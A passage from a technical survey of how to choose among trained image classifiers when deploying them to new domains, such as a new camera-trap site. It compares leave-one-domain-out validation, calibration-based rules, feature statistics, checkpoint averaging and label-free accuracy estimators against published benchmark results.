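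The rule beat pooled validation by 0.097 points on average, with the two data sets weighted equally (95% interval −0.685 to +0.960). It did better on five targets and worse on nine. The average difference was +0.44 points on TerraIncognita and −0.25 on SVIRO, and differences on single targets ranged from +2.7 points at one camera site to −4.3 on one car model. The interval includes both a useful gain and a loss of similar size, so the experiment does not show that the two methods are equally good.

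All 14 configurations the rule chose had a higher $R$ on the source domains than the one pooled validation picked, as Zaveri intended, but only five did better on the target. When the rule's choice ranked between second and eighth by pooled accuracy, it beat pooled validation's choice on five targets and lost on three. When it ranked between ninth and sixteenth, it lost on all six. Zaveri noticed this pattern only afterwards, so it is a reason to test a shorter list on new data, but not evidence that one would work.

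Zaveri compared nine variants of the rule, including shorter lists and penalties for low pooled accuracy, on all four data sets. Their average effects ranged from −0.47 to +0.09 points, and every interval included zero. The lists of two and four each did slightly worse than pooled validation on average.

Some of this is noise from training. On TerraIncognita, the target accuracy of the same configuration varied across random seeds with a median standard deviation of 2.3 points, far more than the average effect of any rule. For 11 of the 14 new targets, whether the frozen rule beat pooled validation depended on the seed. Zaveri trained only the last block of a ResNet-18 and its classifier, for 200 updates, and balanced accuracy at the camera sites was only 20% to 31%, so the result may not hold for fully trained networks.

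Two features of leave-one-domain-out validation could explain why it does not help more. With three source domains, each trial model trains on two, and the best settings for two domains may not be the best for three. The standard deviation is also a rough estimate, because it is computed from accuracies on only three held-out domains. On TerraIncognita it measures how much accuracy varies between three cameras, which may not predict accuracy on a fourth well.

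Liu, Li and colleagues tested the idea on the narrower problem of choosing between checkpoints. They trained networks on two OfficeHome or TerraIncognita domains at a time, tested each checkpoint on a third, and chose the number of training steps with the best average accuracy. They did this for ordinary training and for VREx, which penalizes differences in loss between source domains. In all four combinations of algorithm and data set, target accuracy was 0.03 to 0.59 points lower than with source validation.

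However, the gap between the networks' confidence and their accuracy shrank in all four combinations, for example from 32.3 to 28.6 points with ordinary training on TerraIncognita. Leaving a domain out seems to have selected checkpoints that were less overconfident on new data but no more accurate.

### Holding out a combination

When the new data combine familiar features in an unfamiliar way, as with the bobcat on grass, the team could hold out one combination of animal and background instead of a whole domain. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) tried this on pictures of simple objects. They trained networks to name two attributes, such as shape and colour, left some combinations out of the training data, and tested the networks on those combinations. They compared three ways of choosing a checkpoint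 over more than 3,600 training runs.

Checkpoints chosen by ordinary validation on a tenth of the training data were on average 9.26 points less accurate on the missing combinations than the best checkpoint of the run. Validation on one held-out combination gave a slightly larger gap of 9.97 points. Adding a tenth of the held-out combination's accuracy to the ordinary validation accuracy did not help either.

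Validation accuracy on a single held-out combination is noisy. For a ResNet-18 on pictures of cars, it averaged 68.5% with a standard error of 10.2, compared with 95.9% and 0.3 for validation accuracy on familiar combinations. On a data set of simple white shapes, most networks had 0% accuracy on both the held-out combination and the test combinations, so validating on the held-out combination could not distinguish one finished network from another.

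Both gaps of nearly ten points are large compared with the one in Lu and colleagues' benchmark of wearable-sensor data, where oracle selection beat source validation by nearly 2 points. The oracle in both studies picks the best result on the test data itself, which exaggerates the gap somewhat, but new combinations of attributes appear to leave much more room for a better criterion.

### Ranking by the quality of the probabilities

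Two checkpoints can give the same answers with different probabilities. If one labels a coyote as a bobcat with 55% confidence and the other with 99%, both mistakes lower accuracy equally. Liu, Li and colleagues used two measures that score such mistakes differently.

The negative log-likelihood is the average of $-\log p$ over the validation pictures, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class:

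$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log p_{i,y_i}.$$

A picture adds 0.11 to the sum if the model gives the correct class a probability of 90%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%, so confident mistakes add the most.

Calibration error measures whether confidence matches accuracy. The usual version sorts predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_K$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin:

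$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{K}\frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_b)-\mathrm{conf}(B_b)\big|.$$

Suppose a network labels 60 pictures with 95% confidence and gets 51 right (85%), and labels another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). The calibration error is $0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0=0.06$. In their main experiments, Liu, Li and colleagues used a smoother version with overlapping bins and squared gaps. They also applied it to the probability of every class, not only the predicted one, which gives the class-wise calibration error.

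Their rule first keeps the checkpoints whose source-validation accuracy is within half a point of the best in the run. Among these, it rescales the negative log-likelihood and the class-wise calibration error to run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). It then compares checkpoints by the larger of their two values and chooses the one where it is smallest. For example, a checkpoint with values of 0.4 and 0.5 would be chosen over one with 0 and 0.9. The accuracy filter follows Wald and colleagues (2021), who chose the best-calibrated model among those above an accuracy threshold.

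Liu, Li and colleagues developed the rule on PACS, then tested it on 360 runs on OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, using five training algorithms. Compared with choosing the checkpoint with the highest source accuracy, the rule raised target accuracy by 0.21 points on average (95% interval −0.06 to +0.50). The log-likelihood and both calibration measures also improved on the target, with intervals that excluded zero, so there is stronger evidence for better probabilities than for higher accuracy.

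On PACS itself, the rule lowered accuracy from 80.73% to 80.55%. Picking a random checkpoint from those within half a point of the best source accuracy gave 80.40%, and picking the earliest of them gave 79.98%. So on PACS, differences in source accuracy within that half point were slightly informative, and none of the alternatives improved on picking the checkpoint with the highest source accuracy. Liu, Li and colleagues found no clear difference between the combined rule and either log-likelihood alone or class-wise calibration alone, since all the intervals for the differences included zero.

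The rule also assumes that the checkpoint with the best probabilities on the source domains has the best probabilities on the target. Within the half-point window, the correlation between the source and target rankings was 0.51 on OfficeHome but only 0.09 on PACS and 0.11 on TerraIncognita.

Temperature scaling is a simpler option for a team that mainly wants trustworthy probabilities. It divides all the logits by one constant, fitted on source-validation data, which changes the confidence of each prediction but not the predicted class. Before scaling, the calibration error on the target (times 100) was 5.58 for the checkpoint chosen by source validation and 5.48 for the one chosen by the rule. After scaling, the errors were 5.00 and 4.99, so the choice of checkpoint made almost no difference.

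### Why the accuracy filter matters

Without the filter, calibration error is a very poor criterion. On OfficeHome, it selected the checkpoint from before the first training step in 94.4% of runs, which had an average target accuracy of 2.6%. This happens because a network with an untrained classifier gives each of the 65 classes a probability of about 1.5% and is right about 1.5% of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy almost perfectly.

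| Criterion, without a filter | OfficeHome (%) | PACS (%) | TerraIncognita (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-validation accuracy | 60.87 | 80.73 | 42.74 |
| Calibration error | 2.55 | 73.58 | 41.41 |
| Class-wise calibration error | 1.91 | 52.22 | 28.24 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 60.40 | 80.02 | 42.78 |

The table gives the target accuracy of the chosen checkpoints. Negative log-likelihood avoids the collapse because a network scores well only by giving the correct class a high probability. Uniform guessing over 65 classes gives a loss of $\log 65\approx4.2$, which a trained network easily improves on.

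The coverage score is also fairly unlikely to favour an untrained network, because near-uniform predictions and many mistakes keep that network's coverage low. The risk is probably greater later in training, when the score can drift with the network's confidence and favour a checkpoint that source validation would reject. The score's developers reduced this risk by tuning its settings to agree with source-validation accuracy, but this does not limit how much source accuracy the chosen checkpoint can lose, as a half-point filter on source accuracy would.

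The guarantee that a filter offers is weaker than it looks. Source-validation accuracy is an estimate, and Liu, Li and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the true source accuracy of every checkpoint that passes the filter is within $\delta+2r$ points of the best, where $\delta$ is the tolerance and

$$r=100\sqrt{\frac{\log(2T/\alpha)}{2E^2}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\frac1{n_e}}.$$

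Here $T$ is the number of checkpoints, $E$ the number of source domains and $n_e$ the number of validation pictures in domain $e$. With 51 checkpoints, three domains of 500 validation pictures each and $\alpha=0.05$, $r$ is about 5 points, so the proof guarantees only that the chosen checkpoint is within about 10.6 points of the best. The actual gap is usually much smaller, because this kind of bound covers the worst case.

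A filter can also remove the best model. In the bobcat example, the classifier that used only the animal's shape was the best at the new site but ten points behind at the old ones, so a filter that kept only models within a few points of the top source accuracy would have removed it. Filtering makes sense when the candidates nearly tie on the source data or when source and target accuracy rise together.

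### How much the source domains differ inside the network

If a network represents photographs and cartoons of dogs in much the same way, it may do the same with sketches. This is the reasoning behind many training algorithms for domain generalization, and Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, used it for model selection. They measured how much a network's features differ between the source domains with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For features $z,z'$ from one domain and $w,w'$ from another, its square is

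$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,k(z,z')+\mathbb E\,k(w,w')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(z,w),$$

where $k$ is a function that is large for similar features. If features resemble each other within each domain more than they do between domains, the MMD is large. If both domains have the same distribution of features, it is zero.

Their criterion is the weighted sum

$$0.8\times\text{validation loss}+0.2\times\text{MMD},$$

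and the model with the lowest value wins. The validation loss is the cross-entropy, which is the same quantity as the negative log-likelihood. Like Liu, Li and colleagues, they apply a filter first, but theirs keeps models between the 5th and the 50th percentile of validation loss. This discards the models with the very lowest loss as well as the poor ones.

They justify this with a theorem about $T(\Delta)$, the smallest difference between source and target features that any network can reach while keeping its source loss at or below $\Delta$. They proved that $T$ is convex and never increases as $\Delta$ grows, and concluded that pushing the source loss too low makes the source and target features differ more. The theorem doesn't establish this, because $T$ could be flat, in which case there is no trade-off. $T$ never increases, whatever the data, simply because a higher loss limit allows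 more networks to choose from. The theorem also concerns the gap between source and target, whereas the criterion has to use the gaps between source domains.

Lyu and colleagues compared their criterion with source-validation accuracy for 12 training algorithms, using DomainBed's settings.

| Data set | Algorithms for which the criterion did better | Average accuracy (%), source validation → criterion |
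|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 of 12 | 84.4 → 84.0 |
| VLCS | 8 of 12 | 78.0 → 78.5 |
| Colored MNIST, hardest domain | 9 of 12 | 10.2 → 11.4 |

On PACS, more algorithms gained accuracy with the criterion than lost it, but the average fell because three algorithms had large losses. With RSC, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 81.3%. The results have no uncertainty intervals, and differences of half a percentage point are within the usual variation between runs.

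Colored MNIST is the most interesting case because the relation between colour and label reverses on its hardest domain, as the background does in the bobcat example. The gain was largest there, up to 5.4 points for VREx. But there are only two classes, so 11% accuracy is far worse than random guessing. All 12 selected models still relied on colour, either because the pool contained no better candidates or because the criterion failed to select them.

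The experiment also replaced accuracy with loss, used the filter to remove half the candidates, and added the MMD to the sum. It did not test these changes separately, so the gains may not be due to the MMD.

### Sensitivity to changes in the weights

A network is at a flat minimum if small changes to its weights barely raise its training loss. A distribution shift also changes the loss, so if a network is at a flat minimum, its loss might rise less when the data change. One way to measure sensitivity to the weights is the Fisher information, which for each weight is the average squared derivative of the log-probability that the network gives to a label.

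Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, compared many such measures across a large number of ordinarily trained networks on three domain generalization data sets. They started from a 2007 theory that bounds a model's target error by its source error plus a measure of the distance between the domains. The theory did not tightly explain the networks' accuracy on new domains. Measures related to the Fisher information, the MMD and predictive entropy (how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes) predicted this accuracy well, though the researchers had no theory for why.

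Their result is encouraging for internal statistics. Two of the three measures overlap with criteria already described, and predictive entropy depends on the network's confidence, which also affects the coverage score and the negative log-likelihood. Predicting well across a large set of networks is still a weaker result than choosing better among the top few, where source accuracy is least informative.

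Sensitivity to the weights also has the scaling problem that the coverage score avoids. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$. For an input of 1, the output changes by $b$ per unit change in $a$ and by $a$ per unit change in $b$, so the sum of the squared sensitivities is $a^2+b^2$. This sum is 2 when $a=b=1$ and 4.25 when $a=2$ and $b=0.5$, although the network computes the same function in both cases. A criterion based on such sums could therefore rank two classifiers differently even if they compute the same function. Checkpoints from one run are unlikely to differ in this way by much, but runs with different weight decay could.

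### How many dimensions the features use

The coverage score looks at each neuron separately. A different approach is to ask how many independent directions a network's features vary in. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N$ are the variances along the principal directions of the features, the participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, and a single nonzero variance gives 1. Variances of 10, 2, 2 and 2 give 2.3, because most of the variation is in one direction. Multiplying all the features by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged.

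Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, tested this ratio and a refined version of it. Their version treats the features of each class as a cloud of points and gives more weight to the points that matter for separating the clouds. It comes from a formula for $N_{\mathrm{crit}}$, the smallest number of random directions in which the classes can still be separated at least half of the time:

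$$N_{\mathrm{crit}}=\frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1+R^{-2})}.$$

$P$ is the number of classes, $D$ is the effective dimension of the clouds, and $R$ is their radius. The utility $\Psi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is low if the network has squeezed the clouds together more than necessary.

Chou and colleagues found that a higher dimension predicted better performance on new tasks, although the formula suggests that a low dimension is good because it makes the classes easier to separate. They trained several kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, weight decay, optimizer and random seed, and all of them reached 88% to 95% test accuracy. They then froze each network's features and trained a new linear classifier on them for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Networks with a higher dimension and utility on CIFAR-10 did better on the new classes, while accuracy on CIFAR-10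 was a weak and inconsistent predictor. Their explanation is that a network that compresses its features too far keeps only what its training classes require.

They applied the finding to networks pretrained on ImageNet. PyTorch offers two sets of weights for each of these architectures, and the newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. For RegNet-Y 1.6GF, the older weights have an ImageNet accuracy of 78.0% and an effective dimension of 11.1, and the newer ones have 80.9% and 8.6. On a data set of car models, the older weights reached 53.9% accuracy and the newer ones 40.6%. Across 14 architectures and nine new data sets, choosing the weights with the higher effective dimension and utility was right in 92 of 126 cases, while choosing those with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right in about a third.

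These 126 cases are far from independent, since eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets of different sizes. The criterion was right in 80 of 99 cases for convolutional networks but only 12 of 27 for vision transformers. The advantage also mostly disappeared when Chou and colleagues then trained all the weights on the new task.

More importantly for a camera-trap team, these tests changed the classes. When the classes stayed the same and the pictures were noisy, pixelated or changed in brightness, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was the best predictor and the link with dimension disappeared. This agrees with the strong linear relationship that Miller and colleagues found between accuracy on the original and corrupted images, for corruptions such as fog. At a new camera site, the species stay the same but the background changes, and neither experiment tested that.

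Dimension also needs an accuracy filter, because untrained networks have very high-dimensional features and generalize badly. Chou and colleagues recommend it only for models with similar source accuracy. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, covers the opposite extreme, where training changes a network's features a lot. As the researchers increased this change, accuracy on CIFAR-100 first rose and then dropped sharply, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures did not drop in the same way.

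Other recent tests disagree about whether a higher effective dimension goes with higher or lower ImageNet accuracy. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, found that it went with higher accuracy across 52 ImageNet classifiers, with a correlation of 0.75 after controlling for model size. In Chou and colleagues' pairs, it mostly went with lower accuracy. The direction of the relationship seems to depend on which models are compared, so it is risky to rely on dimension when choosing between training recipes.

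For language models, *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that loss on the training distribution predicts loss on new data better than any geometric measure tested. The effective rank of the last layer's features, another count of the directions in use, had a correlation of 0.83 with the loss on computer code. The partial correlation, which controls for other variables, was 0.12, but one of the other corrections left the correlation at 0.80, so the conclusion depends on how the analysis accounts for differences between models.

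### Averaging checkpoints instead of choosing one

If checkpoints with similar source accuracy differ unpredictably on the target, a team can combine them. SWAD averages a network's weights over the part of training between when the validation loss on the source domains stops falling and when it starts to rise. Cha and colleagues introduced it in 2021 to find flat minima, so it uses the same idea as the flatness criteria but changes the network instead of ranking candidates.

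The argument for averaging does not depend on knowing the shift. Let $L_T(\theta)$ be the loss on a target domain for a network with weights $\theta$. If $L_T$ is convex (bowl-shaped) in the region that contains the checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$, then

$$L_T\Big(\frac1K\sum_k\theta_k\Big)\le\frac1K\sum_k L_T(\theta_k),$$

so the averaged network is at least as good as a checkpoint picked at random. The loss of a neural network is not convex overall, but late checkpoints from one run are often close enough together for this to be a reasonable approximation.

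Liu, Li and colleagues compared averaging with selection in 180 runs on OfficeHome. They approximated SWAD by averaging checkpoints saved every 100 steps, whereas the original method averages at nearly every step.

| Method | Target accuracy (%) | Calibration error (×100) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest source-validation accuracy | 60.85 | 2.61 |
| Half-point filter, then probability quality | 60.97 | 2.36 |
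| Averaged checkpoints | 62.62 | 1.95 |

Averaging gained 1.8 points over source validation, while the best selection rule gained 0.1. The 1.8-point gain is the largest in the experiments, but it comes from one data set.

Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which store the typical mean and variance of their inputs. Averaging weights across checkpoints changes these statistics, so the stored values no longer match. Liu, Li and colleagues recomputed them by running 500 batches of source images through the averaged network. When they kept the values from the first checkpoint instead, target accuracy fell to 48.4%.

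Ensemble of Averages (Arpit et al., 2022) also averages weights during training, but does so in several independent runs and then averages the predictions of the resulting networks. Because $-\log p$ is convex, the log loss of the averaged prediction is at most the average log loss of the networks. This holds for every picture from any target domain, with no assumption about how the loss varies with the weights. For example, if two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct class, their log losses are 0.11 and 2.30, with an average of 1.20, while the average probability of 0.5 has a loss of only 0.69. The ensemble can still have a higher loss than its best member, and the inequality doesn't apply to accuracy. Every network also has to run on each picture, which may matter for a battery-powered device at a camera site.

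Averaging weights within a run still leaves the learning rate, architecture and training algorithm to be chosen by source validation. SWAD also uses the source-validation loss to choose the start and end of the training interval it averages over.

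## Criteria that use unlabelled examples of the new data

The camera at the eleventh site starts taking pictures as soon as it is switched on. Labelling them takes an expert's time, but the team can run every candidate model on them with almost no effort. Domain generalization, by definition, excludes the use of target pictures, so a criterion that uses them relies on information that is not available to source-validation accuracy or the coverage score. A comparison between the two kinds of criterion is fair only if it is reported with the data each one uses.

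Unlabelled pictures show how often each kind of input occurs at the new site and how each model responds, but not which responses are right. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that accuracy on the new data can be determined for every possible classifier only if the training data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together allow only one relation between inputs and labels.

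For example, suppose a classifier answers "bobcat" whenever the tail looks short, as it does for 90% of bobcats and 40% of coyotes. With equal numbers of both species at the old sites, 65% of pictures show a short tail and the classifier is right 75% of the time. At the new site, 80% of pictures show a short tail. If only the species mix has changed, bobcats now make up 80% of the animals and accuracy is 84%. If instead the share of bobcats among pictures with each tail length is the same as before, accuracy is 72.5%. The unlabelled pictures look the same in both cases, so every method needs an assumption to choose between them.

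### Counting confident predictions

Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC). It sets a threshold on the model's confidence so that the share of source-validation pictures below the threshold equals the model's error rate on those pictures. It then estimates target accuracy as the share of target pictures above the threshold.

Suppose a checkpoint labels eight of ten validation pictures correctly, with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.62 and 0.55. Because it made two errors, ATC needs a threshold that two of the pictures fall below, such as 0.70. These need not be the two pictures it got wrong. On ten pictures from the new site, its confidences are 0.98, 0.94, 0.88, 0.79, 0.72, 0.66, 0.61, 0.57, 0.52 and 0.48. Five exceed 0.70, so its estimated accuracy there is 50%. If a second checkpoint gets only seven validation pictures right, but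 six of the new pictures exceed its own threshold, its estimate is 60% and ATC selects it over the first.

ATC assumes that mistakes and low-confidence predictions become more common by the same factor. Garg and colleagues proved that this happens for a linear classifier with one reliable and one spurious feature. The classifier makes mistakes only on examples where the spurious feature points to the wrong label, and its confidence is low on a fixed share of those examples. If those examples become twice as common, both errors and low-confidence predictions double, so the old threshold still works, even if the spurious correlation reverses. But if the reliable feature varies over a narrower range in the new data, ATC overestimates accuracy.

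ATC's estimates were within about one percentage point of the true accuracy on natural shifts of ImageNet. They were off by 6.6 to 18.3 points when the test images showed subtypes of the training classes that were absent from the training data.

These figures come from tests that vary the data and keep the model fixed, but model selection needs a test that ranks many models on one data set. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*. When they ranked ImageNet models on six shifted test sets, ATC had an average Spearman correlation of 0.942 with target accuracy. On three harder shifts, the average was 0.551. The correlation was 0.835 for camera traps but only 0.111 for Camelyon17, the tumour images from a new hospital.

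### Agreement between models

Two models agree on a picture if they predict the same class, which can be checked without labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues computed the agreement of many pairs of neural networks on source and on target data and plotted one against the other on the probit scale. The agreements lay on a line when the networks' source and target accuracies did, and not otherwise. When both lay on a line, the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. For satellite pictures, the slopes were 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement.

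A team can therefore fit the line to agreements and use it to estimate target accuracy from source accuracy. This simple version, ALine-S, adds nothing as a selection criterion, because with a positive slope it ranks the models exactly as source-validation accuracy does. It is still useful as a check, since source accuracy may be a poor guide when the agreements scatter widely around the line.

A second version, ALine-D, can change the ranking. For each pair of models $h$ and $h'$, let $\bar a_S$ and $\bar a_T$ be the averages of their probit accuracies on source and target, and let $g_S$ and $g_T$ be the probits of their agreement. If all the points lie on one line with slope $a$, then

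$$\bar a_T = g_T + a\,(\bar a_S-g_S).$$

Every term on the right-hand side of the equation can be measured without target labels. Each pair of models gives one equation, and with three or more models the equations determine an estimate of each model's target accuracy. A model that agrees with the others more than the line predicts gets a higher estimate than its source accuracy alone would give.

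The method also works on checkpoints from a single run, so it doesn't need many separately trained networks. ALine-D's estimates for such checkpoints were off by an average of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 (a new test set for CIFAR-10) and 3.61 points on ImageNet-V2. Late checkpoints often differ in accuracy by less than that, although an error shared by all the checkpoints would not change their ranking.

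Agreement is a stand-in for accuracy only if models don't make the same mistakes. Two classifiers that use only the background agree on every picture at both the old sites and the new one, while their accuracy falls from 90% to 30%. The matching lines also appeared only for neural networks, not for other classifiers such as random forests. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes an attempt to break the link between agreement and accuracy by re-dividing a data set according to how much blue the pictures contained. This changed how common rare features were relative to dominant ones, and the researchers' theory predicts that agreement then no longer tracks accuracy.

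The check already gives the camera-trap team reason for caution. On iWildCam, agreement had a slope of 0.411 and an $R^2$ of only 0.424, while accuracy had a slope of 0.700 and an $R^2$ of 0.738.

### Reweighting the validation pictures

Importance weighting gives each validation picture a weight equal to its kind's share of the target data divided by that kind's share of the validation data. Suppose 80% of the validation pictures show daylight scenes and the rest show night scenes, but only 40% of the target pictures, taken at a new site, show daylight. A daylight picture then gets a weight of 40/80 = 0.5 and a night picture gets 60/20 = 3.

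| Model | Accuracy by day (%) | Accuracy by night (%) | Ordinary validation accuracy (%) | Weighted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 | 88 | 74 |
| B | 90 | 75 | 87 | 81 |

The weighting reverses the ranking, and the new ranking is correct if each model is as accurate on the new site's night pictures as on the old ones. In general, the weight is the density ratio $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$, where $p$ is the density of source inputs and $q$ is the density of target inputs. The weighted average loss on source data then equals the expected loss on the target if the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged and every kind of target picture also occurs in the source data.

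Nobody knows the density ratio for photographs. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, estimated it with a small classifier trained to tell source pictures from target pictures. If this classifier gives a validation picture the probability $M$ of being from the source, the weight is

$$w=\frac{n_s}{n_t}\cdot\frac{1-M}{M},$$

where $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of source and target pictures it trained on. With equal numbers, $M=0.2$ gives a weight of 4 and $M=0.01$ gives 99, so a few pictures can dominate the estimate.

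Their method, Deep Embedded Validation (DEV), reduces this variance in two ways. It computes the ratio from the candidate network's own features, where source and target usually differ less than they do in the raw pictures. It also uses the fact that the weights should average 1. If their average in the sample is too high by chance, the weighted loss is probably too high as well, so DEV adds a correction:

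$$\hat R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[w_i\ell_i+\eta\,(w_i-1)\big],\qquad \eta=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w\ell,w)}{\mathrm{Var}(w)}.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on validation picture $i$. If the correlation between the weighted losses and the weights is $\rho$, the correction multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$.

You et al. tested DEV on choosing learning rates and one other setting for networks adapted from one domain to another. The table gives the chosen models' target accuracy (%) on VisDA, where networks are adapted from rendered images to photographs, and on Office-31, which consists of three collections of pictures of office objects.

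| Criterion | VisDA | Office-31 |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 66.36 | 82.58 |
| Importance weighting with features from a pretrained network | 54.72 | 83.69 |
| DEV without the correction | 70.22 | not reported |
| DEV | 72.42 | 87.75 |
| Oracle | 72.55 | 88.16 |

DEV came within half a point of the oracle on both. But Musgrave and colleagues got a much less favourable result with their million checkpoints. Source-validation accuracy had the highest average score for six of their ten training algorithms, and on two of the four groups of data sets, one of which was Office-31. They also point out that $\eta$ can become enormous when the weights hardly vary, so DEV's scores have no bound. In both studies, training had already used unlabelled target pictures to bring the two domains' features together. A network trained without this step would probably have a larger gap between them, and so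 more extreme weights.

The assumption that inputs and labels keep the same relation can fail badly. In the earlier bobcat example, the shape is as reliable at the new site as at the old ones, but the background becomes misleading. An animal with a bobcat's shape on a coyote's background is a bobcat 31% of the time at the old sites and 90% of the time at the new one. Importance weighting gives more weight to old examples where shape and background conflict, because such conflicts are more common at the new site, but it keeps their old labels. It estimates 56% accuracy for the model that uses only the shape and 80% for the one that uses only the background, while the true figures are 80% and 30%.

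Real shifts can also combine several changes. For example, a new camera might photograph different animals through a dirty lens. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without labels have mostly relied on strong assumptions about where the change originates, and it addresses cases where the population changes and the data quality drops at the same time.

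### Statistics of the target features and predictions

Xie, Wei and colleagues introduced the Dispersion Score in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023). It groups the target pictures by predicted class and measures how far the centre of each group lies from the centre of all the features in feature space. Unlike the feature dimension that Chou and colleagues measured on source data, it depends on the target pictures. The score relies on well-separated groups corresponding to the right classes, but a network that separates pictures by background, such as grass or rocks, would also have well-separated groups.

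The nuclear norm uses the network's probabilities instead of its features. The predictions for $n$ target pictures and $k$ classes form a table $P$ with one row per picture. The score is the sum of the table's singular values divided by $\sqrt{n\min(n,k)}$. For four pictures and two classes, it is 1 if every prediction is 100% confident and each class is predicted twice, 0.71 if every prediction is 100% confident but for the same class, and 0.5 if both classes get 50% every time. The score is therefore higher when predictions are confident and spread over many classes. Deng and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.856 for the nuclear norm on the three hard shifts where ATC averaged 0.551.

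This assumes that the classes are fairly balanced. If 95% of the animals at the new site are deer, an accurate model gets a low score for predicting deer nearly every time. Deng and colleagues found that the nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 40% as many pictures as the most common one. Many camera sites are probably more imbalanced than that.

The projection norm measures how much a network's weights change when it learns from a candidate's guesses. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, compute it in three steps. The candidate labels the target pictures, a fresh copy of the pretrained network trains on these pseudo-labels, and a reference copy trains on the same number of source pictures. The score is the distance between the weights of the two copies,

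$$\lVert\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}-\tilde\theta\rVert_2,$$

and a larger distance predicts more errors. The idea is that the less the target data overlap with the training data, the less of the candidate's knowledge the pseudo-labels pass on.

Across corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the projection norm had an average rank correlation of 0.99 with the test error. This correlation compares data sets for one fixed network, so it is not evidence that the measure can rank networks. Distances between weights are also hard to compare across architectures with different numbers of weights. Choosing among checkpoints from one training run would require an extra round of training for each checkpoint. The method also needs many target images. On CIFAR-100, its $R^2$ fell from 0.972 with 5,000 images to 0.942 with 1,000 and 0.466 with 100.

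### Results on the same benchmarks

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label-free criteria on 29 shifted test sets, including the four benchmarks on which Liu and colleagues tested the coverage score. It left out methods that need extra training, such as the projection norm. The table gives Spearman correlations with target accuracy across models.

| Target data | ATC | Agreement | Nuclear norm | Dispersion |
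|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.708 | 0.909 | 0.769 | 0.772 |
| OfficeHome | 0.911 | 0.936 | 0.594 | 0.541 |
| VLCS | 0.472 | 0.777 | −0.036 | 0.145 |
| TerraIncognita | 0.370 | 0.422 | 0.440 | 0.438 |
| iWildCam | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.103 | 0.273 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.296 | −0.637 | 0.632 | 0.747 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.219 | 0.473 | 0.449 | 0.475 |

Agreement was the best of these four on PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS, but on Camelyon17 it ranked the models largely in reverse. None of the ten criteria reached a correlation of 0.7 on either camera-trap data set. Another criterion, which compares the mix of predicted classes with the mix of labels in the validation data, had a correlation of −0.960 on Waterbirds. The new data there contains only waterbirds photographed on land, so the predictions of a model that labels every picture correctly are as far as possible from the validation mix.

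On the four domain generalization benchmarks, each target had 30 models, covering two architectures, three kinds of pretraining and five random seeds. Much of each correlation probably comes from distinguishing the six combinations of architecture and pretraining, which is easier than ranking similar checkpoints. For one target of NICO++, a data set of objects against different backgrounds, ATC had a correlation of 0.952 over all the models but 0.455 among the ten it ranked highest.

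The choice of candidates may also explain a conflict between the two 2025 benchmarks. On iWildCam, the nuclear norm had a correlation of 0.876 in Deng and colleagues' test and 0.103 in ODP-Bench. Deng and colleagues used 66 networks that differed in architecture and learning rate, and scored them by macro-F1, which gives rare species the same weight as common ones. In ODP-Bench, Yu, Li and colleagues trained one network for each of 30 architectures and ranked them by accuracy. Biologists who care about rare species could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the nuclear norm from those who care about total counts.

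### When the pictures are worth waiting for

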